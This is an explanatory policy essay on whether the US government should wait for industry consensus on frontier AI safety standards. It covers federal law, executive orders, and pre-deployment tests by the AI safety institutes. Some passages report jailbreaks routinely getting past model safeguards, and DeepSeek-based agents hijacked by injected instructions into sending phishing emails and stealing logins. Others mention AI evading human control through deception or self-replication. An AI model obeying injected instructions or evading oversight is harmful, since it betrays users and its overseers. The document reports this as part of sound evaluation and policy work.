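# Should governments wait for industry consensus before joining in AI safety standards and testing?

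## Standards, safety tests and who moves first

AI safety standards are written requirements for how developers test advanced AI models, what safeguards they build in and how they monitor the models afterwards. Companies and governments both work on these standards, but people in AI policy disagree about which should act first and how long the other should wait. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

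In the United States, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. These controls monitor models in critical areas, for example to keep a model from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. No federal agency has specified what the standards must contain, so the companies will decide. The promise follows from an accord that the six signed in September, and it is voluntary, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

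However, California already has a frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines the state's choices in implementing it. On 3 December, the Justice Department also announced guidance for prosecutors who review compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Officials drew attention to controls on AI agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing, according to *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (EconoTimes, 2026). Company lawyers will probably take that as a hint about the content of the January standards, but the guidance covers how prosecutors judge compliance programmes and doesn't list what the standards have to include.

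### From a measurement to a rule

Much of the argument about sequencing runs together four things: standards, safety evaluations, audits and regulations.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees US federal agencies for the president, defines "standard" in Circular A-119, a set of instructions to those agencies (OMB, 2016). A standard consists of rules, conditions, guidelines or characteristics for products and production methods, intended for common and repeated use. The definition includes definitions of terms, test methods and management practices, but not institutional codes of ethics. A company's published AI principles are therefore probably not a standard, while a procedure that its engineers must follow before every release could be. It is less clear what to call a procedure that only one company uses, and it is unclear from the January promise whether the six will write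 one text or six.

A safety evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do that could cause serious harm, and whether its safeguards work. An evaluation done before the model's public release is usually called pre-deployment testing. An audit is a check on whether a company meets existing criteria, done by someone independent of the people who did the work. A regulation is a legally binding requirement. OMB adopts the World Trade Organization's definition of a technical regulation, which differs from a standard in that compliance is mandatory.

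To test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, a tester might give it 200 programs with known flaws and ordinary hacking tools, and find that it breaks into 60 per cent of them. Nobody can tell from this measurement alone whether the company should release the model. Another tester might get 80 per cent from the same model by allowing more attempts or switching the safeguards off.

The measurement becomes a standard when people agree on a written procedure that specifies which programs and tools to use, how many attempts to allow, and whether safeguards are on or off. Two laboratories can then compare results. The standard may also set a threshold, for example that a developer whose model scores above 50 per cent must limit access to customers it has vetted. The choice of threshold depends on how much risk people will accept and who bears it, so an experiment cannot supply it, and a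 company's interests are most likely to differ from the public's on this choice. OMB makes a similar distinction in the Circular, under which agencies can ordinarily give less scrutiny to standards that set out measurement or testing methods and are mainly empirical than to standards with less objective content.

An auditor can now check that the developer ran the test as written and limited access when the score required it. A government can go further and copy the standard word for word into a rule that makes the procedure a condition of release and penalizes developers who ignore it.

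President Trump's executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to develop benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities and asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, as Michigan Public reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order creates no licensing, permitting or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. So the government may learn that a model is very good at breaking into software, but the order gives it no power to delay or block the model's release.

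The path also shows why an audit is hard to do early. OMB's wider term for audits, inspections and certificates is conformity assessment, which it defines as a demonstration that "specified requirements" are fulfilled, so somebody has to specify the requirements first. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the September accord provides for independent assessments without defining who qualifies to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the complaint follows from OMB's definition regardless of who makes it.

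Under Stan's deadlines, companies hire their external auditors by 31 December and have their standards in place a month later. This may be harmless, since an auditor could use the month to learn how the company works. But if the auditor helps write the controls, it will later be judging its own work, one of the conflicts Desai warns about.

### Four roles for a government

The question of whether a government should wait has more than two answers, because a government can take at least four roles, and each role differs between standards and tests.

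| Role | In writing standards | In testing models |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Follows the drafts | Reads the results that companies share |
| Participant with expertise | Sends staff to drafting committees, where they argue and vote | Advises companies on their own tests, for instance on weapons or cyberattacks |
| Tester or convener | Brings companies and outsiders together to draft | Runs its own tests |
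| Rule maker | Makes a standard binding | Makes a test a condition of release |

The largest change comes in the bottom row, where the government makes rules that companies must follow. In the rows above, it only participates, and a company can ignore a result it dislikes. People who warn against early government involvement are often thinking of binding rules, while those who recommend it often mean something closer to a seat on a committee, so the two groups can disagree less than they appear to.

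A government can also treat standards and tests differently. In 2026 the United States waited for industry on standards but mostly not on tests. Under the June order, it set out to test models itself. With the September accord, it brought the companies together and let them decide the content. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as a self-regulatory framework that relies on independent audits and internal controls.

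Safety testing and standard-setting affect each other. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government testing institutes are well placed to help write standards because they have technical staff and official standing, and can bring companies and researchers together. Some also evaluate models, which gives them scientific insights that standards writers can use. If that is right, a government that delays testing will have less to offer when it joins the drafting. However, the argument is based on the institutes' characteristics, with little experience to support it, since the paper acknowledges that their involvement in standard-setting had so far been fairly limited.

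Testing raises a problem that observing does not, because a test result is worth little if people suspect that politics shaped it. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried a report that staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, were informally reporting to an office of the White House, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. This matters more for how a government should set up its testers than for when they should start.

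### The 1995 Act and Circular A-119

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe the usual path for safety standards in the United States, which predates concerns about frontier models. Safety experts in an industry informally converge on good practices, and private standards bodies turn some of these into formal standards. If the government later regulates the subject, it can refer to those standards instead of writing its own. International bodies try to harmonise the results across countries. In the European Union, legislators often pass a general requirement first and standards bodies then fill in the detail.

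O'Keefe and colleagues describe this approach but say it is not necessarily the best one. They list drawbacks including slow procedures, weaker democratic accountability and a greater risk of capture, since industry employees make up much of the membership of standards bodies. But the practice is widespread. Federal regulations contain about 6,000 references to private standards, according to *U.S. Standards System*, a page on an American National Standards Institute information site.

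Congress put the practice into law in section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*. Federal agencies "shall use" technical standards from voluntary consensus standards bodies, which are private organisations that follow rules of fair procedure. An agency may depart from this if compliance would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical", but its head must explain why to OMB. OMB's detailed instructions are in Circular A-119, last revised in January 2016. Agencies still report under the circular, and the Department of Energy's *OMB A119 Federal Participation Activities* (2026) provides templates for the annual submissions.

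On a quick reading, all this favours waiting. Private bodies write standards, the government uses them, and an agency that wants to write its own has to justify doing so. Under the Circular, an agency should not develop its own standard if a voluntary consensus body is already working on one that would probably suit the agency and arrive in time.

According to the same sentence, however, the agency should instead take part in the body's work, or at least monitor it. The Act is firmer, since agencies "shall" consult the private bodies and "shall" participate in developing technical standards when that is in the public interest and compatible with their missions, priorities and budgets. Agencies can participate only while a standard is still being developed. So Congress and OMB ask them to participate in the meantime, or at least observe, and to hold off only on writing a rival text.

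OMB specifies that agency staff should participate on an equal basis with other members. They may chair committees if the members select them, and may vote at each stage unless the law or their agency forbids it. They should avoid even the appearance of undue influence. Their presence does not mean that the agency endorses the outcome, which answers the worry that joining early would commit the government to it.

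These duties leave agencies a good deal of discretion. An agency can lawfully decline to participate if it decides that it lacks the budget or that participation would not serve the public interest. It can also decline to use a private standard that is "impractical", which OMB defines to include any case in which the standard would fail to serve the agency's needs or be less useful than another one.

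The instruction not to write a rival text also applies only if a consensus body is already working on a suitable standard that will be ready in time, and it is uncertain whether any body meets those conditions for frontier AI. In 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* reported that standards bodies had concentrated on terminology and on AI in general, and that the main international committee was slow, typically revising its standards every five years. Where no suitable standard exists, OMB lets an agency write its own, use one from elsewhere or ask a standards body to develop one.

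Neither the 1995 Act nor the Circular makes private agreement a condition for running a test. Regulators still decide how much risk is acceptable where Congress has given them that authority, so in the cyberattack example such an agency could adopt a private body's test and set its own threshold. The Circular binds only executive agencies, and Congress can legislate at any time. Advocates of waiting can fairly cite the 1995 Act to argue that private bodies should write the standards, but the Act gives no reason for the government to stay out of the process.

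### What consensus means

The phrase "industry consensus" tends to obscure the technical meaning of "consensus" in standards work. OMB defines it as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity", which a body reaches after considering comments and objections through a fair and open process. One company, even a very large one, cannot block a standard just by refusing to agree.

General agreement is only one of five attributes that OMB requires of the process. The process must be open, so that interested parties can take part without discrimination. It must also be balanced, with meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties and "no single interest dominating the decision-making". Due process means published procedures, adequate notice of meetings, time to review drafts and an impartial way to resolve conflicting views. There must be an impartial appeals process for complaints about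 procedure.

By this measure, an agreement among six AI developers is not a consensus standard, even if all six sign it. They share an interest in what developers have to do and what it costs them, so a process that admitted only developers would fail on openness and balance. A standard that one of the six opposed to the end could still qualify, provided that the committee included other groups, such as academics, customers and security specialists, and dealt with the objection fairly.

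A government that waits for the leading companies to agree could therefore be waiting for a text that does not count as consensus under its own rules. Agencies could still use such a text, because OMB allows them to use other widely used standards when no consensus standard would do the job, but they would have no duty to prefer it. If the government instead waits for consensus in the formal sense, its absence may make that consensus harder to reach. OMB notes that agency participation can make an important contribution to achieving balance, although a standards body can achieve balance without civil servants.

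There are three positions on who should move first. Supporters of "companies first" want the government to wait until AI companies have agreed on standards among themselves. Supporters of "government from the start" want public bodies to test models, help write standards or set binding terms before the companies agree. Supporters of a "joint and staged" approach want companies and government to develop standards together, which would be voluntary at first and become binding later.

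## How the US government tested AI models from 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025 the US government acted before AI companies had agreed on safety standards. Federal agencies published guidance, asked companies for promises, ordered them to report on their largest models and tested two models before release. However, the agencies needed each company's permission to run the tests, and the reporting requirement came from an executive order that President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The period is therefore better evidence about early government participation than about early binding rules.

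### Guidance and promises in 2023

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework. Congress had told NIST to write the framework, which the agency describes as voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. NIST started work in July 2021, asked the public for comments, held three workshops and published two drafts, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Laurie Locascio, its director at the time, said NIST had heard from more than 240 organisations in industry, academia, civil society and government.

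NIST's *AI RMF Development* describes the process as "consensus-driven", but a federal agency ran it and published the text under its own name, so the framework isn't a consensus standard in OMB's sense. Companies were one of several groups that contributed, and nobody asked them to agree among themselves first. The framework helps an organisation find and manage risks in general, but it isn't a safety test and sets no score at which a developer should hold a model back.

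The White House came closer to following industry in July 2023, when it announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to carry out internal and external security testing before release and to share information with each other and with governments, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). They also pledged to work with standards-setting bodies.

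The companies' testing promise was to red-team their systems, which means simulating attacks or misuse to find weaknesses. The tests would cover misuse, societal risks and national security concerns such as biology and cyberattacks. Many AI companies already did this kind of testing, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), so the government was partly writing down existing practice. But the companies had not settled how to test or which results should stop a release.

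Some observers wanted the promises to become law, including Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who called them a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations" in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2023). His view is an early version of the joint and staged position. The case for letting the companies agree first also depends partly on whether they kept their promises.

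### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It dealt with "dual-use foundation models", a category that overlaps heavily with frontier models. The order gave three examples of how such a model could be dangerous (Federal Register, 2023). It could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A model could fall into the category even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

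Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to make developers of these models report three kinds of information to the government:

- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs), and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, with a description of what the company had done to meet safety objectives

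The order had to set out which models it covered before anyone had agreed on tests for dangerous capabilities, so it used the amount of computation in training as an interim measure. The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if the machines could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster of that size would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about twelve days at full theoretical speed, or in about a month at 40 per cent of that speed.

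A developer can estimate how much computation training will take before it starts, so the government could ask for reports without first settling how to measure danger. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the rule could miss a dangerous small model or cover a harmless large one. To address this, the order required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions itself and update them regularly.

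The order required companies to disclose test results before the government had a standard for testing. Companies had to begin reporting within 90 days, by late January 2024, while NIST had 270 days, until late July, to produce guidelines on red-teaming. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests would have had few results to disclose, and section 4.2 did not require government approval before a model's release.

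On standards, the order was closer to the usual American practice. The government was supposed to contribute expertise to private standards, much as under the 1995 Act. The order directed NIST to write guidelines "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards" and to start developing benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities. It also directed the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

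The reporting duty was based on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a think tank, describes as a Cold War-era law that lets the president act to ensure the nation's defence. Separate provisions directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. The White House based these provisions on an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Because the administration used powers Congress had already granted, it could act within months, but a later president could also undo the order without Congress's approval.

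### The AI Safety Institute and its agreements

After the order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines for AI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In February 2024 the institute gathered more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations into a consortium to work on them. In July it published voluntary draft guidance for public comment, which asked developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk and manage it before deployment. The institute wrote the draft without waiting for the companies to produce a common text.

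On 29 August 2024 the institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding, which set up a framework for it to access their major new models before and after public release. The institute would also research with them how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and would work with the UK AI Safety Institute to give them feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST said this work built on the executive order and the 2023 commitments.

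Under these agreements, the institute needed the consent of each company whose model it wanted to test. It could begin with Anthropic and OpenAI without waiting for them, or the rest of the industry, to agree on a method. But it had no such arrangement with developers that didn't sign, and the memoranda did not make release conditional on a good test result.

### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

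The British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists four areas of testing: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The o1 tests covered only the first three, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. NIST says only that access in both cases lasted "a limited period". The institutes ran separate tests and gave each company their findings before release.

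In rough outline, staff tested Sonnet by trying early versions of the tests on a set of practice tasks, reading the results for faults that might be holding the model back, and adjusting their prompts and software. They then ran the full set and wrote up the findings. In many tests the model worked as an agent, meaning it could use software tools over many steps. It received a task and a list of tools, proposed a command, saw the output and tried again until it succeeded or ran out of steps.

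For the American cyber test, the institute used 40 challenges from public hacking competitions, which Stanford University researchers had collected in a benchmark called Cybench. In each challenge, the model had to break into a system or solve a puzzle to find a hidden string of text. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately, partly to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. The institutes could test without an industry standard because they used academic and competition material, fixed some of its bugs and added their own tasks.

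| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 cyber challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber tasks at "apprentice" level solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improvement of machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
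| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

These results are for models from 2024, and the differences are smaller than they look. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) count 14 tasks at apprentice level, which they define as the skill of someone with one to three years of professional experience. The gap between 36 and 29 per cent is therefore a single task, as is the gap between 32.5 and 35 per cent on the American challenges.

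The scores also changed between the two exercises. The technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives the upgraded Sonnet 46 per cent at apprentice level, up from 36 per cent in the earlier report, on 13 tasks instead of 14. One more success and one fewer task would be enough to produce that rise. (The summary of the o1 report also gives o1 46 per cent, but the results section and NIST's announcement both give 36.) A rule restricting models that scored above 40 per cent would have treated the same Sonnet model differently in October and December, though fortunately no rule was tied to the score.

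The clearest difference was on the American cyber test, where o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. But no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes, and the hardest had taken almost 25 hours. Experts at the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American institute with the cyber work by reading records of the models' attempts and commenting on how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. A government can bring such experts into testing early on, whether or not a standard exists.

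In biology, the American institute gave the models multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research and compared their scores with those of PhD-level experts. Sonnet did worse than the experts on cloning procedures, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. The o1 model generally scored below the experts except on tables. But it matched the experts on the cloning questions when testers ran it 20 times and took its most common answer, so whether a model appeared to be at expert level could depend on the testing procedure. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

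The American institute got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's refusals. The British institute found that testers could "routinely" circumvent the safeguards. NIST adds that these results were consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, and that developers can have other protections against misuse.

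US AISI and UK AISI warned against taking the results as a sign of whether either model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested early versions, for a short time and in a few areas. The version of o1 lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, and its faults in using tools may have lowered its scores. Most of UK AISI's cyber tasks were at the two lowest levels of difficulty. Only two were at expert level, and none required the skills of a state-backed attacker. UK AISI concluded that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had.

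NIST also published its findings only after the models were released, four weeks later for Sonnet and 13 days later for o1. It announced no changes that either company had made in response, so it is hard to say whether the tests made either release safer. The tests did show that government testers could get access to unreleased models, run a broad set of evaluations and report to the developer in time, without an agreed industry standard. They also revealed practical problems, such as unstable scores and too few hard tasks, that anyone writing a standard would have to solve. Some people who want companies to agree on standards first might reply that measurements this preliminary should not shape standards at all. That would be a good reason to keep thresholds out of the law for a while, but a weak reason to delay testing, since the institutes found these problems by running the tests.

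### From the Safety Institute to CAISI

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda revoked by the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The order's general preamble criticized diversity policies, open borders, climate extremism and overregulation, but did not discuss AI. The order directed White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind or replace it as appropriate.

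The revocation removed the basis of the reporting duty but did not close the AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, the Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

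CAISI's assigned tasks changed less than this language suggests. The Department of Commerce told it to reach voluntary agreements with AI developers, evaluate capabilities that could threaten national security, and help industry develop voluntary standards. It was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The institute had already tested models for cyber and biological capabilities in 2024, also under voluntary agreements. In January 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) still described CAISI as testing the most advanced American and foreign models.

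The larger change was in the purpose of the testing. CAISI was to compare American AI with that of adversaries and look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and ensure US dominance of international AI standards. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. MacKenzie seems right about the testing of cyber and biological risks. But a body with the job of helping American AI to win has a reason to judge American models less harshly than Chinese ones, so Carvao's reading is partly persuasive even if the staff and methods stayed the same.

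The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was similarly mixed. It called for innovation led by the private sector and said that the revoked order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", according to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). But it also gave the government a good deal of testing to do. One heading in the White House's *AI Action Plan* calls for the government to be "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models". CAISI was to work with frontier developers on those evaluations, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, listed the section on evaluations among the plan's promising recommendations, but noted that its value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

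The plan also kept much of the earlier work on standards. The Commerce Department was to convene the NIST consortium to develop new ways of measuring AI, and CAISI was to hold meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to compare evaluation practices. Over time, regulators were to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. NIST's framework would stay, but its references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion would be removed, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation.

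### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It compared them with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. CAISI didn't need a memorandum of understanding to test DeepSeek's models because they were available to download. But this also meant that CAISI tested them after release, too late for DeepSeek to fix problems before the public had the models.

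NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. Under a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

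A business choosing a model could use this information, and a gap between 94 and 8 per cent is far too large to be explained by a few unlucky tasks. But the American institute had also got past most of Sonnet's safeguards a year earlier, using different techniques, so weak safeguards were not limited to Chinese models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. That may matter to users, but it is a different kind of risk from cyberattacks or biological weapons.

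Between 2024 and 2025, the presentation of the results changed more than the methods. In 2024 the institutes warned that their comparisons were only an aid to research and could not rank models reliably. In 2025 Lutnick said that the DeepSeek report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Such conclusions could go further than the results supported, even if the results were accurate. For example, NIST reported that one American model was 35 per cent cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. When CAISI later evaluated DeepSeek V4, it found the model more cost-efficient than the most cost-competitive American model in the comparison on five of seven benchmarks, although about eight months behind the leading American models in capability.

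### What carried over and what was lost

The voluntary part of the system survived a change of president and party. NIST still had a testing centre with a mandate to sign agreements with developers, a focus on cyber and biological risks, and a role in helping industry write standards. This suggests government testing had support well beyond the administration that started it, although the centre's purpose was easy to change.

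The main loss was the reporting duty, and voluntary tests are a poor substitute for it. The duty applied to any company above the threshold, whereas the 2024 agreements covered two. Companies also had to report things that a tester can't learn from a nearly finished model, such as what they planned to train next and how well they protected the weights from theft. After January 2025 the government had to rely largely on companies to volunteer this information.

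Attention to models escaping human control also seems to have faded, at least in the testing mandate. The 2023 order included this danger in its definition and asked for test results on self-replication. CAISI's list of example risks omitted it and mentioned covert malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. The Action Plan proposed a research programme on controlling AI systems, so the subject remained in federal policy.

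President Trump could revoke the binding rule in a day because it was an executive order, and he could have done the same if every AI company had agreed to it beforehand. Its revocation therefore doesn't show that the rule failed because it came too early. A statute would have been harder to remove, but Congress had not passed one. The June 2026 order on frontier models contains several tasks similar to those in the revoked order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, though it made the government's access to models voluntary.

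## How Washington turned to company-led standards in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration set out to test frontier models itself and decide which ones needed testing. In the following months, officials used export controls to take two models out of use, a plan for a supervised self-regulatory organisation stalled, and six companies signed a set of promises at the White House. By December the administration had a testing framework that it refused to publish, and it had left the safety standards to the companies.

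### The June order

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, after a long argument about which part of the government should test models. Some officials wanted the testing in the Commerce Department, which housed CAISI, and others wanted it in the national security agencies, according to an industry source in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

The text of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* mostly favours the security side. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

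The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that level. By the same date they had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model still in development was covered
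- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- choose, together with officials, the "trusted partners" who would get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure

The 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model, so the government would usually see it some time before the public does.

The trigger in the 2026 order is a measured capability, which is closer to the actual danger than the computation threshold in the 2023 order. But the test is classified, so a developer can't easily apply it alone and may have to ask the government. The testing is also narrower than in 2023, since it covers only cyber capabilities.

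In an analysis for the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the order a minor win for the tech industry because an earlier draft had given the government 90 days with each model. But he noted that the government would still define which models were covered, and that people in the industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) similarly called the order "voluntary in form" but described the classified benchmarks and the review window as significant new mechanisms.

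The government therefore had the NSA decide what counts as a dangerous level of cyber capability instead of waiting for companies to agree. A company could still decline to take part.

Section 3 of the order does not authorize a licensing requirement, but that limit applies only to actions under that section. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers agencies already had under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

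### Export controls on two models

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic may have disabled the models for everyone because a company with customers in many countries can't easily check every user's nationality.

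OpenAI also made significant changes to its Sol model before release, at the government's request. Both companies objected that the government's moves were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that by July the government had approved the newest models from both companies before their wide release. By then the companies and the government were praising each other for collaborating, but this followed threats of export controls, licensing requirements and negotiations with agencies that sometimes disagreed with one another.

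Officials stopped the use of two models. This was a direct command, and it went further than the reporting duty in the 2023 order. At the time, no published standard specified what would trigger such a step, and even the NSA's classified threshold wasn't due until August.

In 2026, the administration used binding force early, against individual companies and without a written rule. Companies facing such action have a strong reason to want written standards, even ones they dislike, because they can at least plan for them.

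By the start of July, the government was negotiating voluntary standards with AI companies for the release of new models, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). The standards were supposed to set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use a model in the United States and abroad, an issue that had just caused trouble for Anthropic. The Financial Times said an announcement might come within a week.

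### The secret testing framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework required by the June order was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework at a meeting in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Fortune (2026).

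At that meeting the officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it later in the month, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). In November the administration was still withholding the details, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

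The framework's general outline is public because the June order prescribed it. The framework should explain how a developer finds out whether a model is covered, how the government protects the developer's secrets during the 30 days, and how the developer and the government choose the trusted partners. Outsiders don't know what score makes a model "covered", or what officials do when a model does badly.

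The NSA has a reasonable case for keeping its hacking tasks secret. If it published them, developers could train their models on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worried the government. But these risks are a much weaker reason to hide the testing procedure. In 2024 the British AI Safety Institute kept most of its cyber tasks private and still published how it ran the tests and what the models scored.

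The secrecy creates a practical problem even for the government. Semafor found that people in the industry worried that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer their models, because they didn't know enough about what they would be agreeing to. The secrecy also makes the framework a poor basis for a common standard, because an auditor can't check a company against a text the auditor isn't allowed to read, and a standards committee can't improve it. The June order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some of what the testers learn could still reach the people who write standards, though the agencies decide how much to share.

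### Bessent's plan for a supervised self-regulator

While the security agencies were finishing the framework, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was working on a more ambitious idea. According to Claims Journal, he helped develop a proposal for an independent body that would vet the safety of AI models with industry input and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The body would be patterned on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation of US brokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan a few days earlier.

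The proposal responded to the events of June. Technology executives had complained that the government's interventions were ad hoc, and Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-enabled cyberattacks. The plan would have given both industries a larger part in setting safety standards, under a public supervisor. Of the ideas the administration considered in 2026, this one came closest to the joint and staged position.

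The proposal was also at an early stage when Bloomberg described it on 20 July. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had explained which tests the new body would run, who would pay for it, or what the SEC, which supervises securities markets, would do about privately held AI companies. A White House official said only that the administration was considering several proposals.

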